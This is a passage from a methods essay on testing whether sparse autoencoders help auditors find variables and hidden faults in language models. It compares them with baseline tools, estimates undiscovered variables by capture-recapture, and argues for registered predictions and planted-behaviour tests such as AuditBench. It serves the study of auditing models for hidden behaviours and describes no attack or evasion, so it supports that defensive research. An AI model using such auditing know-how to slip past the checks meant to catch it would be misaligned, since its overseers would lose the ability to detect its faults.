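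| Both, duplicates merged | 288 | 26 | 9% | 65% |

The SAE is worse on both measures, but it found six variables that the baseline missed, so using both methods raises the total from 20 to 26. An auditor looking for dangerous behaviour might be willing to follow up 200 more leads to find six more problems.

But this doesn't yet support the claim, because the two methods together used three times as many leads as the baseline alone. The baseline should also get 200 more leads. If these yield four new variables, the baseline reaches 24, and the SAE's advantage with equal numbers of leads is two variables. If they yield nine, the baseline reaches 29, three more than the two methods found together. It needs only six to draw level, a success rate of 3%, compared with 20% on its first hundred leads. It might still fall short if it keeps producing the same ideas, which is when a different kind of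 method is most useful.

Comparing methods by their number of leads is fair only if each lead takes equally long to check. If people can dismiss most latents at a glance, checking 200 of them may take less time than checking 100 suggestions from a language model, so it is better to compare hours and computing costs.

### Estimating what both methods missed

Nobody has a full list of the variables in a natural model, so researchers can't calculate recall. They can still measure precision and count the confirmed variables that only the SAE found. To estimate how many variables remain undiscovered, they could use capture-recapture, a method from ecology. A biologist catches some fish, marks them and puts them back. If half of a later catch has marks, the first catch probably contained about half the fish in the lake.

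Here the SAE found 12 of the baseline's 20 variables, or 60%. If it found 60% of all the variables, the total would be 18 divided by 0.6:

$$\hat{N} = \frac{18 \times 20}{12} = 30$$

The two methods found 26 variables between them, so the estimate implies that four are missing, but 14 are. The estimate assumes that the SAE is equally likely to find a variable whether or not the baseline found it, but the SAE found only six of the 20 that the baseline missed, or 30%. Variables that are hard for one method to find tend to be hard for the other. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) describes the same technique in software engineering, where it helps teams decide whether to keep inspecting a document for defects.

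Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues (2020), in *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys*, replace the assumption of independence with a range. They express the link between two methods as an odds ratio. In the example, the odds that the SAE finds a variable are 12 to 8 if the baseline found it and 6 to 14 if it didn't, which gives an odds ratio of 3.5. The number that both methods missed is then

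$$\text{missed} = \text{odds ratio} \times \frac{6 \times 8}{12} = 4 \times \text{odds ratio}$$

If the two methods are assumed to be independent, the odds ratio is 1 and the estimate is four missing variables, while a ratio of 3.5 gives the correct 14. Researchers who don't know the ratio but believe it lies between 1 and 5 can estimate that there are 30 to 46 variables in total. They have to base that belief on information from outside the data, because they can't measure how strongly the methods depend on each other from two overlapping lists. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources for this reason, although Sun and colleagues warn that some forms of dependence can't be tested even then.

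Planted variables could supply the missing ratio. Suppose the SAE and the baseline together confirm 11 variables in a natural model, with three found only by the SAE, four only by the baseline and four by both. They would have missed an estimated three variables if their findings were independent, but ten or eleven if the ratio of 3.5 from the planted test applies. This estimate works only if the two methods tend to miss the same variables to a similar degree in both models.

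Two SAEs would be a poor pair for such an estimate. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg propose that a dictionary of limited size recovers the most common features first, whatever its exact size. They found that about 70% of the features in dictionaries with 4,096 latents had matches in all five larger sizes they trained. Two dictionaries could therefore agree on the common variables and both miss the rare ones, which would make the list look nearly complete.

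The estimate can also be too high. If the SAE and the baseline shared only three variables because they were good at finding different kinds, the estimate would be 120. It would also be too high if a judge failed to notice that two descriptions refer to the same variable. Missing two of the 12 matches would raise the estimate from 30 to 36.

### Registering predictions before the experiment

There is no list of the true variables in a natural model, but investigators can still make predictions that might fail. Before the experiment, they record which variable to change, on which prompts, and how much the behaviour should change. Another team then runs the experiment.

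Kendiukhov's study shows why the steering strength should be registered in advance. At the registered strength, a difference-of-means direction repaired 46% of the damage to the brightness estimate, while a random vector of the same length repaired 5%. At twice that strength, the difference-of-means direction repaired 89% and the random vector 66%. Someone who chose the strength after seeing the results could have reported the 89%, even though a random vector achieved most of that repair.

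A correct prediction isn't necessarily a discovery, because it may have been obvious. Researchers can check this by asking people who know the model, but haven't seen the SAE's output, to predict the result of the same experiment. If they also expect the result, the SAE's output added nothing new. The investigators with only the baseline tools should also register predictions, with the same number of attempts.

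Testing on past discoveries would take fewer resources. *Before the Action* (2026) reconstructs what people knew before they reached a conclusion and asks language models for hypotheses, with controls to stop later information from leaking in. Researchers could do the same with a model fault that developers have since explained. An automated investigator would need a training cut-off before the explanation became public, because otherwise it might remember the answer.

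### Results for and against the claim

The result depends on both the number of variables confirmed and the reason for any gain:

| Result at equal budgets | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Investigators with the SAE confirm more, and a partly random dictionary gives no such gain | Supports the claim |
| The ordinary and partly random dictionaries help equally | A list of topics helps, but there is no evidence that training the dictionary matters |
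| No gain, although the dictionary has latents for many of the missed variables | Counts against the current tools, while better labels or investigators might still help |
| No gain, and the dictionary has no latents for the missed variables | Counts against these SAEs as a discovery method |

Forty variables may be too few to tell these results apart. Suppose that, at equal budgets, the investigators with the SAE find nine variables that the others miss, and miss three that the others find. If each group were equally likely to be the one that found each of these 12 variables, a split at least this favourable to the SAE would occur about 7% of the time. With three times as many variables and the same proportions, 27 against 9, such a split would occur about 0.2% of the time. Variables in the same model aren't fully independent, so the test should also cover many models.

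### From planted variables to natural ones

Success on planted variables would be weaker evidence about natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Julian Minder and colleagues, who found that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, interpretable part of a model's representations. A behaviour that develops gradually over ordinary training may be more widely spread and harder to find. Somebody also has to describe a variable to plant it, so planted variables can't show whether SAEs find concepts that people have no words for.

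Failure to find planted variables is also imperfect evidence that a dictionary would miss natural ones. A dictionary trained before the planting, like the one in AuditBench, may miss a planted behaviour but still represent variables that the original model learned by itself. The test should therefore include dictionaries trained on the altered models.

Developers' records of past faults could provide an intermediate test. A company could give investigators an old model with a fault that it has explained internally but never published. The fault would have arisen naturally, and the company would already know its cause. However, such records contain only faults that existing methods found, which favours the baselines. An SAE that did well on them would therefore have passed a hard test, but one that did badly might still find faults missing from the records. Only registered predictions about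 current models can test that possibility.
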